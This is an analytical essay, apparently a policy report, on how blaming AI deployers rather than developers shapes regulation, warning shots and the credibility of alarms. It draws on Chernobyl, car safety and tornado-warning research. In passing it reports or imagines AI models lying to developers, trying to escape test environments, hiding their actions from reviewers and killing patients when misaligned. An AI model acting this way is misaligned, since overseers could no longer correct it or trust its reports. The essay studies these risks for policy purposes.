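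Richards and colleagues suggest that this reaction arose partly because victims had no recourse. If so, people may demand laws most strongly when they have nobody to hold responsible. A company that accepts blame and promises a fix could reduce that demand by giving victims someone to complain to.

The finding is weaker evidence against the oversight claim than it appears. When no company is known, the responses necessarily come from other people, so the table compares different kinds of reaction. Deepfakes of schoolchildren also provoke anger for reasons unrelated to whether anyone knows who made them. Richards and colleagues do not treat the database's incidents as representative, partly because almost all the reports are in English.

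Deepfakes also fit Stone's theory because they have a clear intentional cause. Nobody in Westfield had publicly identified the culprit, but people knew that somebody had made the images deliberately. This may explain why the legislative effort focused almost entirely on punishing perpetrators. Richards and colleagues note that the debate largely ignored the social media companies that made perpetrators hard to trace. But the federal bill would also have required AI tools to disclose that their images were generated.

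### Responses without much accountability

Most companies named in the database disclosed little. Of 163 reports tagged as responses, only five were official statements that met the database's definition. Others recorded companies blaming someone else. After a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The developer was blaming deployers, and the remark moved attention to the hospitals.

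Existing law seems to have mattered more than publicity. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents that harmed users and drew a response, and in which one company both developed and deployed the AI. In three, authorities held the company accountable, in some cases using existing trading or data laws. In the rest, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. Seven incidents are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that blame has more effect when someone already has the power to act on it.

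Government deployers attracted surprisingly little response, even when people knew who they were and the harm was serious. Richards and colleagues found only one case, in which Detroit's police changed their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The police kept using the technology and continued to praise its benefits. Blame for deployment did lead to rules on deployment in this case, but with the help of a court.

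Separating the developer from the deployer may also protect the developer. Richards and colleagues found no responses from big technology companies when another business had deployed their language models, but did find responses when a company had deployed its own chatbot, such as Microsoft's Tay, which posted racist messages in 2016. The oversight claim barely addresses this problem, because the public could successfully demand better conduct from deployers and still get no response from the company that made the model.

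Repeated accidents can shift blame from the driver to the manufacturer, because people start looking for what the cars have in common instead of attributing each crash to an inattentive driver. The database contained 41 Tesla crashes in this group of incidents. People often blame the driver in such cases, but journalists reacted differently when Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. After one hit a police car in California, the third such collision reported, a journalist asked why Tesla was allowed to provide a system it admitted was unfinished.

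### When people blamed the algorithm

Blaming an AI system can also lead its deployer to change. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes a case from September 2020, when a Twitter user posted two long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and the face of Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other. Twitter's algorithm cropped both images to show McConnell. Many people repeated the test with other faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*. Twitter abandoned the algorithm and said it had been wrong to use any algorithm to decide whose face appeared.

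Shaffer Shane thinks it helped that the posts blamed the algorithm itself for racism, rather than the more complicated system of people and technology around it. The accusation was easy to understand and kept its meaning when people copied the posts into news articles. An explanation of how Twitter chose, tested and supervised the algorithm might have been more complete but would have spread less easily.

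This is one writer's interpretation of one case, and the case led to a company decision, not a law. It does show that the remedy need not target what people blame. The public blamed an algorithm, and Twitter, which had deployed it, decided not to use one. Deployment may therefore improve without people blaming the deployer, especially when the same company controls both the system and its use.

### Duties that deployers already have

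Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for deployers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring and in judging creditworthiness. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

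These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The Act also has gaps where deployment may be dangerous. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, and a coding agent working on a cost tracker would probably not count as high-risk.

The duty to inform the provider is particularly relevant to the dispute between the two claims because a rule on deployment can also produce evidence about models if deployers report dangerous behaviour to the developer. A developer that hears from many customers could notice a pattern that no single customer would see. But the duty to report risks and serious incidents may not cover every destructive attempt that a reviewer stops, so developers could still miss much of the evidence.

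Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier AI Act. In discrimination cases over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, the law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Under a rule like this, assigning more fault to the deployer reduces the developer's share.

Contracts can change who ends up paying for an AI failure. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the developer and deployer are usually both companies, so they can agree in advance how to share losses. A hospital that expects to be liable for an AI tool's mistakes could demand a safer tool or a promise of compensation from the developer. This gives developers an incentive to improve their models even if only deployers are legally liable. This incentive will be weaker if a small deployer has to accept a large developer's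 standard terms.

These laws show that governments can regulate deployment, but not that public blame caused them to do so. The European Commission first proposed the AI Act in 2021, long before agents such as Kiro were in use. Lawmakers may write duties for deployers because experts recommend them or because they resemble existing rules for other products. A law would support the oversight claim only if people had blamed deployers and then pressed for the rules that followed.

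### Whether rules for deployers crowd out rules for developers

Support for overseeing deployment could come at the expense of support for regulating models. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found a similar effect in climate policy. Their paper *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019) reports six experiments on a carbon tax and a much weaker measure, which enrolled households in green energy unless they opted out. Introducing the weaker measure reduced support for the tax. One experiment involved people who worked in policymaking.

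Hagmann and colleagues think the green energy measure, the weaker of the two policies, gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. The effect disappeared when the researchers described the tax as less costly and told participants how little the green energy measure would achieve, yet support for the green energy measure did not fall. People were apparently willing to support both policies once they understood that one could not replace the other.

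Chater and Loewenstein extended the argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). The "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, and the "s-frame" as a matter of the system in which individuals act. They argue that companies often promote the i-frame because it draws attention away from regulation. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

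Something similar could happen with AI. Peer review is cheap and easy to understand, and someone who thinks it solves the problem may see little need to test models before release. A developer that opposes such testing would then have a reason to support rules for deployers. But whether a measure counts as individual or systemic depends on the alternative. Rules for AWS are systemic compared with disciplining one engineer, but they may look like a minor fix compared with regulating every model on the market.

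Other research suggests that crowding out is not inevitable. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that focusing on people's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and could increase it. They studied personal behaviour, while Hagmann and colleagues studied a competing policy, so both results can be right. People may treat their own efforts as a sign that they care about a problem, but a new government measure as a sign that someone has dealt with it. Rules for deployers are closer to a government measure than to personal effort.

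If the climate results carry over, how a company words its explanation could matter a good deal. For example, it could say that peer review will catch most destructive actions but won't make its agent attempt fewer of them. People who heard this would have less reason to treat the review as a substitute for a better model.

None of the experiments on blame described earlier measured support for regulation. In related research that Nguyen and colleagues cite, people who read about AI systems committing moral violations attributed more wrongdoing to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. People may therefore need to hear explicitly about a deployer's failings before they think of regulating deployers. Another study that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay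 more.

An experiment on whether blaming deployers builds support for overseeing deployment would have to ask about each kind of rule separately. A single question about "regulating AI" could show no change if support for compulsory peer review rose while support for testing models fell. The researchers would also need to tell participants whether one engineer or the organisation was at fault, because only an organisational failure suggests that employers need outside supervision.

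### American cars before 1966

The history of car safety in the United States provides a longer test of the oversight claim, with the driver as the user and the manufacturer as the developer. Awad and Levine treat this history as a warning that people who blame drivers neglect the design of cars. But blaming drivers also produced regulation of drivers, as the oversight claim would predict. In the first half of the twentieth century, states introduced driving licences, traffic codes and laws against drunk driving.

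They did much less to protect people inside a car when it crashed. From the 1940s, researchers such as Hugh DeHaven studied how a vehicle's structure and interior affected injuries. A driver could be entirely at fault for a collision and still die because of a badly designed steering column. Correctly identifying who caused the crash did not reveal that design problem.

In 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car manufacturers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired private investigators to look into Nader's life, and its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that year, which led to federal safety standards for new cars. President Johnson signed it on the same day as the Highway Safety Act, which required states to have safety programmes covering matters such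 as driver education.

Congress therefore regulated manufacturers without abandoning rules for drivers. This is evidence against the strongest version of crowding out, in which support for one kind of rule prevents support for the other. A weaker version, in which support for one kind delays the other, is still possible because the rules for drivers came decades earlier. Blaming drivers may have contributed to the delay, but so may the industry's political influence and the time it took to learn how crashes injure people.

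The existing approach also seemed to be working. US road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in the early 1920s to about 5.5 in 1966, but Americans drove so much more that around 50,000 people died that year. Someone looking only at the falling rate could believe that better drivers and roads would eventually solve the problem. AI deployers could create a similar impression if better supervision steadily reduced failures per task while the number of tasks grew faster.

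### The two Chernobyl reports

After a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, Soviet officials mainly blamed its operators. In a report that year based largely on Soviet information, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, mentioned weaknesses in the reactor's design but emphasised human errors and violations of operating rules. In 1987, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp.

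In 1992, after more information became available, INSAG revised its account to put much more weight on the reactor's design. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it could be. Some of the actions INSAG had earlier called violations had not been against the rules. INSAG still found fault with the operators and the way the plant was run.

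The first explanation was risky because other plants used the same type of reactor. Careful operators could reduce the danger at each plant, but they could not remove a flaw they didn't know about. Companies that deploy the same AI model are in the same position if it has a hidden fault.

Although the official explanation blamed the operators, Soviet engineers began modifying the remaining reactors, including their control rods and fuel, well before INSAG published its second report. The explanation misled people outside the programme more than it misled the engineers responsible for repairs. An AI developer could likewise retrain its model after an incident while publicly blaming a customer. The model would become safer, but the public and other developers would learn little about why it had failed.

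Blaming the people who ran the plant also helped build support for better supervision of plants, and that supervision remained useful after the explanation of the accident changed. INSAG's first report introduced the term "safety culture", which the group later developed into a set of expectations for how organisations run nuclear plants. Its second report applied the idea to designers and regulators as well as operators.

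INSAG could correct its account only because it obtained information that the Soviet authorities had not given it in 1986. Outside investigators of an AI failure face a similar difficulty, because the deployer or developer usually holds the records of what the agent saw and did and knows which model it was running. A requirement to keep logs and share them with independent investigators would regulate deployment, and it would also let investigators discover when the deployer was not the main cause.

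## When an incident works as a warning shot

Although Soviet officials blamed the operators at Chernobyl, the accident changed nuclear policy in other countries. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that shaped policy on other technologies, an Italian referendum led to the closure of every nuclear power plant in Italy. The International Atomic Energy Agency created two treaties, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance after them. Blaming the operators did not prevent public alarm about reactors, but other governments had little reason to trust the Soviet account, and contamination had spread across Europe.

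Many people who fear an AI catastrophe hope that a smaller AI failure will prompt new policy. Whether blaming a deployer would hinder that depends partly on how accidents lead to policy changes.

### What counts as a warning shot

A warning shot is an incident, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people to act against a larger danger. Writers on AI use the term inconsistently. One definition that AI Impacts quotes requires a global catastrophe, while Gwern's requires that no serious damage occurs. AI Impacts prefers "warning sign", meaning any event that raises concern about a particular existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). A related term, "fire alarm", means something that lets everyone know that action is due and that others will find it acceptable.

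"Warning shot" describes what people could learn from an event, whereas the terms in the table describe the event itself. The same event can therefore be both a near miss and a warning shot.

| Event | What defines it | When it could be a warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | It could have caused serious harm but did not | When people see that luck prevented the harm |
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers arranged the conditions and contained the danger | When people believe the same thing could happen outside the laboratory |
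| Disaster | It caused great harm | When people expect something worse to follow |

Laboratory demonstrations have so far persuaded few people outside the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape from test environments, and that humanity responded with "a collective shrug". They think people shrugged partly because the behaviour was rare and occurred in contrived settings, where a model might only have been playing a role.

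Some of the behaviours seen in the laboratory are also appearing in products, but people often dismiss them as "glitches", according to Mariami Tkeshelashvili in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote a report on loss of control over AI for the US think tank, expects people to lose control gradually. A model would first withhold information, then mislead people, then act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. Such a gradual loss of control may never produce a single event that everyone notices.

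### How events open the way to new policy

Political scientists have studied a similar question since the 1980s. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) builds on a theory by John Kingdon, who interviewed people involved in US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three largely independent "streams": problems that people want the government to address, policies that experts and campaigners have developed, and the political climate. A "policy window" opens briefly when somebody can connect a problem to an available policy while the climate is favourable.

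A "focusing event" can open a policy window. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. The event is called "potential" because researchers can only tell how much attention it attracted by looking back, usually over about two years. Calling a recent AI incident a warning shot is likewise a prediction about how people will respond.

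The 2019 paper rejects Birkland's earlier view that focusing events make the causes of a problem clearer and so narrow the debate about what to do. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave people an opportunity to promote solutions they already had. Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, which contained many provisions the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later. The debate over aviation security took in a wide range of older ideas instead of concentrating on weapons screening and cockpit doors.

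The causes people discuss don't determine the policy either. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, politicians and journalists blamed guns, violent entertainment, poor parenting and a lack of money for prevention. Congress could do little about entertainment or parenting, and the gun lobby was strong, so federal laws mostly increased penalties and paid for school security and prevention programmes, which Congress had the power and the votes to do.

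This matters for AI because rules for deployers are often easier to adopt than rules for model training. A hospital regulator can require staff to check an AI system's decisions, but it probably has no authority over the company that trained the model. If AI incidents follow the same pattern as Columbine, one could lead to rules for deployers even if most people blame the model. Someone who saw only those rules might wrongly conclude that blaming the deployer had diverted attention from the developer.

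People threatened by an event also try to influence how others interpret it. After the accident at Three Mile Island, supporters of nuclear power told Congress that the plant's backup systems had worked and presented the accident as a success, which they could do because there was no visible damage. Birkland also notes that opponents of change often benefit from waiting, since attention fades and the drawbacks of acting become clearer. A deployer that promises an internal review after an AI failure may gain time in this way, whether or not it intends to.

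Several events close together can have more effect than one. Kingdon found that every mention of aviation accidents in the transport interviews came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago. A second crash can make the first look like part of a trend rather than a fluke. But Birkland suspects that events can also become so frequent that people are desensitized and stop paying attention.

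### Eight conditions for success

In mid-2026, AI safety researchers who want to halt work towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) proposed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet. They applied the first seven to several kinds of event, including cyberattacks on infrastructure, but left out the eighth because it depends mostly on what campaigners and policymakers do beforehand.

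| Condition | What it requires | A cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a real chance of happening | Plausible, since hackers have attacked power grids and a fuel pipeline |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Plausible, because existing AI agents can already carry out much of an attack |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if people lose water, fuel or power |
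| Sudden | It creates a moment that people share | Uncertain, because attacks may get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Doubtful, unless the damage or the AI's role is extraordinary |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI progress contributed to it | Probable, if there are clear traces of an AI agent |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful, since AI can also help defend against attacks |
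| Ready response | Advocates have a credible policy to offer | Not assessed |

Past cyberattacks show why disruption to everyday life matters. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol to the southeastern United States. The hackers never reached the pipeline's control systems, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued to panic-buy fuel. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and it made little impression outside the security community.

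To work as a warning shot, an attack that uses AI must provoke a backlash against AI, which is the hardest condition for it to meet. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had used its coding agent to carry out most of an operation autonomously. The company argued that it should keep releasing such models because the abilities that help attackers are also crucial to defenders. If the public accepts that argument, an attack could increase demand for AI. The Soviet satellite Sputnik had a similar effect in 1957, when it frightened Americans into spending far more on science and education rather than slowing down.

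If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight only about 17% of the time (0.8 to the eighth power). An explanation that halved the chance of people attributing the event to AI would cut that to about 8%. At the original 17%, ten such events would have an 84% chance of including at least one that met every condition, but only if the events were also independent of one another. A public that dismisses one incident is probably more likely to dismiss the next.

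History suggests that not all eight are necessary. One of AI Impacts' examples is the hole in the ozone layer, which scientists discovered in 1985. It was not a sudden disaster, and scientists had predicted that chemicals called CFCs would destroy ozone. Yet within two years governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a global plan to phase out CFCs. Clear evidence of the cause may have made up for the lack of a dramatic event.

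The backlash condition also depends on the researchers' goals. They want to restrain AI development, so they count stronger defences as a failure. Kapoor and colleagues, who consider resilience the most neglected defence, could count the same response as a success. Whether an incident worked as a warning shot depends on which larger danger it was supposed to warn about.

### Who has to get the blame

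An incident meets the attribution condition if people believe that AI progress contributed to it, whether or not they are right. Companies' public explanations therefore matter, because an accurate investigation published a year later may be too late to affect the response.

Investigators can struggle even to tell that AI was involved. If someone used a chatbot to help create a dangerous virus, the virus itself might show no sign of AI use. The company running the chatbot might have deleted the conversations, or the person might have spread the work over several accounts and models. AI's role in hacking is easier to trace. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how fast the attackers' code changed was a clear sign that an AI agent was writing it.

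Even if people know that AI was involved, they can blame the wrong part of the industry. The researchers fear this would happen if police used armed robots against a crowd. The event would easily meet the visceral condition, because films have taught audiences to fear such machines. But people might blame the robots' manufacturers and the police departments that deployed them, and ignore the companies developing the AI that made the robots possible. The researchers add that this might not matter if people turned against AI as a whole.

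Attributing an incident to AI is therefore a separate step from attributing it to a developer, and explanations that blame deployers differ in how they affect each step. Someone who says "The police should never have armed an AI system" accepts that AI played a part but focuses on the police. Someone who says "The officer made a mistake, and the technology was not involved" denies that AI played any part. Only the second explanation would make the event fail the researchers' attribution condition. Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" is closer to the second.

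Blaming a user can also turn a warning shot into an argument for faster development. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the danger had always been AI "wielded by the wrong hands", and that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the companies might argue that a smarter model would have noticed. Both explanations could be partly true, but they would still present the public with faster development as the remedy, which Yudkowsky and Soares think increases the danger.

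Companies are well placed to promote such explanations. In *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, Csernatoni (2026) observes that the companies developing the most advanced systems have considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. But they don't have complete control, as the sceptical coverage of the Kiro outage showed.

### Whether people need preparing

In the most hopeful view, AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, and people will respond to the small failures. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a common prediction that AI will have a "Chernobyl moment" that leads countries to cooperate and put safety ahead of speed. Developers replace their models often, and models can be very capable at some tasks and poor at others, so a dangerous system might well try something harmful and fail.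 Governments also find it easier to respond to visible harm than to act on a forecast.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in May 2025 that this hope is misplaced because events don't explain themselves. Elmore imagines a misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients. The story would probably unfold like this:

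1. News of the deaths comes out one hospital at a time, and each hospital offers its own explanation, such as a power cut or a faulty software update.
2. Lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients, and commentators discuss the poor state of hospital technology.
3. Many people settle on one of these explanations before anyone knows the scale of the disaster.
4. Investigators eventually identify the AI system as the cause, but much of the public has lost interest or doesn't believe them.
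5. When a similar event happens, people worry less because they have heard such claims before.

In this scenario, explanations that blame deployers appear without anyone planning a campaign to shift the blame. Hospitals are responsible for power supplies and software updates, so these explanations are familiar, and each hospital sees only its own part of the disaster.

Elmore believes that a warning shot works when people already understand what such an event would mean, and gives a personal example. Elmore had long thought about whether machines could learn human language and what that would imply, so seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation quickly changed Elmore's mind and led to a new career months later. Most people who saw the same thing did not go on to start a campaign group, as Elmore did. Elmore therefore wants campaigners to teach a general view of the danger rather than specific scenarios,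 which people might mistake for predictions.

Birkland's account of September 2001 partly supports this argument, because the people who benefited most already had proposals ready. But supporters of nuclear power and opponents of gun control were prepared as well, so preparation does not guarantee success when others are preparing people to draw the opposite conclusion. Elmore's own experience with ChatGPT is that of one person with an unusual interest in the subject, so it is a poor guide to how a whole country would react.

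Others agree that preparation matters but focus on institutions rather than public understanding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists research questions, including which events would matter to which decision-makers, what emergency plans AI projects and the US government should have, and how a response could address the whole range of risks instead of only the latest one. Another is whether researchers could arrange controlled demonstrations convincing enough to act as warning shots.

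The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed five levels of severity for signs that people are losing control of AI. Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether people can still reverse the problem. At Level 3 they can, although several warning signs may have appeared together. At Level 4 they may be losing that ability, and the system may be hiding what it is doing or working against safety measures. Agreeing on such levels in advance would make it harder for a company or government to call every incident a glitch, provided outsiders can get the records they need to assess what happened.

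Evidence on whether the public is ready to support AI rules comes mainly from organisations interested in promoting them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards won whenever they were an option. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that is right, an incident might lead to rules without frightening people, as long as it makes them care enough about rules they already favour.

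Persuading people about catastrophe was harder. In its first round of tests, Engagious used messages citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The testers then rewrote the script as the full extent of a real incident involving the AI company Hugging Face became known. They were doing what Elmore recommends, though on a small scale and after the incident.

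### An oil spill and a pandemic

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil. The following year, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which phased in double hulls for oil tankers and banned some tankers from the sound.

Birkland describes three explanations for the spill: a crew that wasn't paying attention that day, weak regulation of tankers, and America's enormous demand for oil. The first resembles blaming a user or deployer for an AI failure. If Congress had accepted only that explanation, the natural remedy would have been better training or a new captain. But Congress also regulated the technology, requiring a change in the ships so that a careless crew would be less likely to cause a spill.

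But the response did not extend to dependence on oil, the largest of the three causes. AI Impacts notes that public concern about climate change also rose around this time, but considers this mostly unrelated to the spill. The *Exxon Valdez* spill was a successful warning about oil tankers, but at most a weak one about dependence on oil.

The possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory led to much less. AI Impacts recorded some efforts to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, but no significant policy changes by December 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares found that such research was continuing around the world with few restrictions in August 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to end public funding for it. They argue that even a small chance that such research had killed millions of people should have been enough reason to ban the riskiest experiments.

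COVID-19 did far more harm than the oil spill, so the amount of damage can't explain the difference. Attribution probably explains part of it, because everyone knew where the oil came from, while scientists still disagree about the origin of the virus. But the cases also differ in other ways. Congress could regulate tankers in American waters, whereas restricting dangerous research everywhere requires many governments to agree. The origin of the virus also became a partisan dispute. Two cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

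Sometimes an event changes policy on something that did not cause it. AI Impacts rates the relevance of mad cow disease to genetically modified crops as low, since the disease spread through animal feed. Yet opposition to genetically modified organisms rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans followed. The cloning of Dolly the sheep in the same period may also have contributed, though it harmed nobody. People can come to distrust a whole category of technology without working out which part failed, so campaigners could conceivably use an AI incident caused by a careless deployer to build support for limits on AI development.

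### When blaming the deployer narrows a warning shot

Experiments on elections offer some evidence that suspicion can spread this way. In two of the studies in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people in the United States read about political campaigns using AI to deceive voters. Although the wrongdoers were users of AI, readers became more supportive of stopping AI development and use completely, and of stricter oversight of AI in elections. Among people who had not read about deception, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already supported a ban.

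These studies compared people who read about deception with people who did not, not explanations that blamed users with explanations that blamed models. Blaming the model might have increased support for a ban even more. The results also do not show whether the effect lasts. But they are evidence against the idea that naming a human culprit stops people from wanting to restrict the technology.

Similarly, in December 2026 a coalition of US state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. According to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the letters followed a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas that had been linked to AI chats. The prosecutors asked developers to change their products, even though a mass shooting has an obvious human culprit and they are used to blaming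 people for crimes. But they asked only for safeguards against gun violence, not for limits on how capable models may become.

Blaming the deployer is thus more likely to narrow the response to an incident than to prevent one, as long as people still believe that AI played a part. The history of research on human subjects suggests that even a narrow response can reach widely. In 1972, the public learned that researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The researchers were plainly to blame, but the response went beyond them. This scandal and an earlier one at a school in New York led to the National Research Act of 1974 and to review boards at the thousands of institutions that use federal money for research on people.

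Such rules do little about a race between developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks), in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms everyone equally. Suppose two companies each believe there is a 10% chance of disaster whichever wins. If a warning shot raises their estimate of the damage from 100 units to 1,000, each company's expected loss rises from 10 to 100 whether it wins or loses. Neither company gains a reason to slow down, because losing the race would not protect it.

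The warning could even speed up the race. A company may believe that the chance of disaster is 10% if it wins but 20% if its rival wins. If the warning shot then raises its estimate of the damage from 100 units to 1,000, winning reduces its expected loss by 100 units instead of 10. In the model, a warning shot helps only if it is severe enough for governments to change the incentives, for instance by making companies liable for the damage. If deployers bear all the liability, it will affect developers only through lost sales or contract terms.

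The assumptions are extreme, because real companies also worry about their reputations, staff and regulators. But the model shows a limit on what deployment rules can achieve. Requiring people to review an agent's actions would reduce the harm at Level 3 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, where people can still step in. At Level 4, a system that conceals its actions might get past the same reviewers. If an earlier warning shot had led only to a review requirement, people would be unprepared for that kind of failure.

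## Whether raising the alarm over small failures costs credibility

Someone who fears that a future system will hide its actions has a reason to treat every AI incident as a warning about models, even when a deployer's mistake explains most of it. But if campaigners present each misconfigured permission as proof that models are dangerous, and each time the company shows that its access controls were at fault, people may no longer believe the campaigners when they give a more serious warning.

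In the earlier worked example, an incident with misconfigured controls raised a careful person's estimate of the chance that the model was dangerous from 20% to 24%. The incident is some evidence of danger, but far from proof. How much credibility is lost by overstating such evidence depends on how people react when warnings don't come true, and most research on those reactions is about weather warnings.

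### Why warnings disappoint

People can feel let down by a warning even when the person who gave it did nothing wrong.

| Kind of warning | What is wrong with it | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The event did not happen, or had nothing to do with the danger | People blame an AI agent for an outage that a power cut caused |
| Exaggerated alarm | The event is real, but the claim goes beyond the evidence | A campaigner says one deleted system proves that agents are out of control |
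| Correct warning of a risk that did not come about | Nothing | An engineer rightly sees a 10% chance of a serious deletion this year, and none happens |

On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people, as Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner describe in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. The eruption feared during the 1976 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière never came, but according to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, later assessments found the evacuation justified. Failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan (2014) and Whakaari in New Zealand (2019) drew lasting criticism.

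A single outcome can't show whether a warning of a 10% risk was correct. Someone who gives ten such warnings, all accurate and about unrelated events, has a 35% chance of seeing none of them come true (0.9 to the tenth power). If that happens, observers can't tell from the outcomes whether this person assessed the risks accurately or made up all ten warnings.

Blaming the deployer can make a sound warning look like a false alarm. If a critic says that the model caused an outage, the reply "user error, not AI error" sounds like a refutation. Suppose the critic instead says that an agent with too much access chose a destructive fix, and that other companies using the agent should check its permissions. An announcement about misconfigured access controls would then confirm that the agent had too much access, and it wouldn't contradict the rest of the warning.

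Many people care why a warning failed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked Americans who had recently been through severe weather to define a false alarm. Over 80% described a predicted event that did not happen. More than three-quarters of those people also commented, without prompting, on whether anyone was to blame. Some thought such warnings were unjustified, and others thought the forecasters had been right to issue them.

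### What tornado warnings show

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado is confirmed at the place and time the warning covers. By that definition, about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. This share, called the false alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can compare areas.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 with the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher, holding other factors constant. The pattern held when they measured the share over different areas and periods.

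This is the most serious evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but it is indirect, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Trainor and colleagues collected more direct evidence by asking people, within a month of a warning, what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter or do anything else to protect themselves.

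Yet the same people had little idea how often warnings were false alarms. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, although the true false-alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Their ratings were unrelated to the true ratio and did not predict what they did. If people in counties with high ratios had learned to distrust warnings, they would probably have noticed more false alarms. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result, and some other difference between the counties may explain it.

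In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found no sign that false alarms made people ignore tornado warnings. On average, about 87% of warnings in participants' counties were false alarms, but participants guessed 39%. Neither the actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who have sheltered from a tornado that never came remember the false alarm.

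Fifty-eight percent of participants agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. Many also said they felt relief and gratitude when a tornado did not appear. These responses are self-reported, and some participants may have given the answer that sounded responsible.

Older studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect either. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) summarises the research as showing that false alarms generally don't reduce appropriate responses as long as people understand the basis for the warning. That condition may be hard to meet with AI, since warnings are often based on a company's private records.

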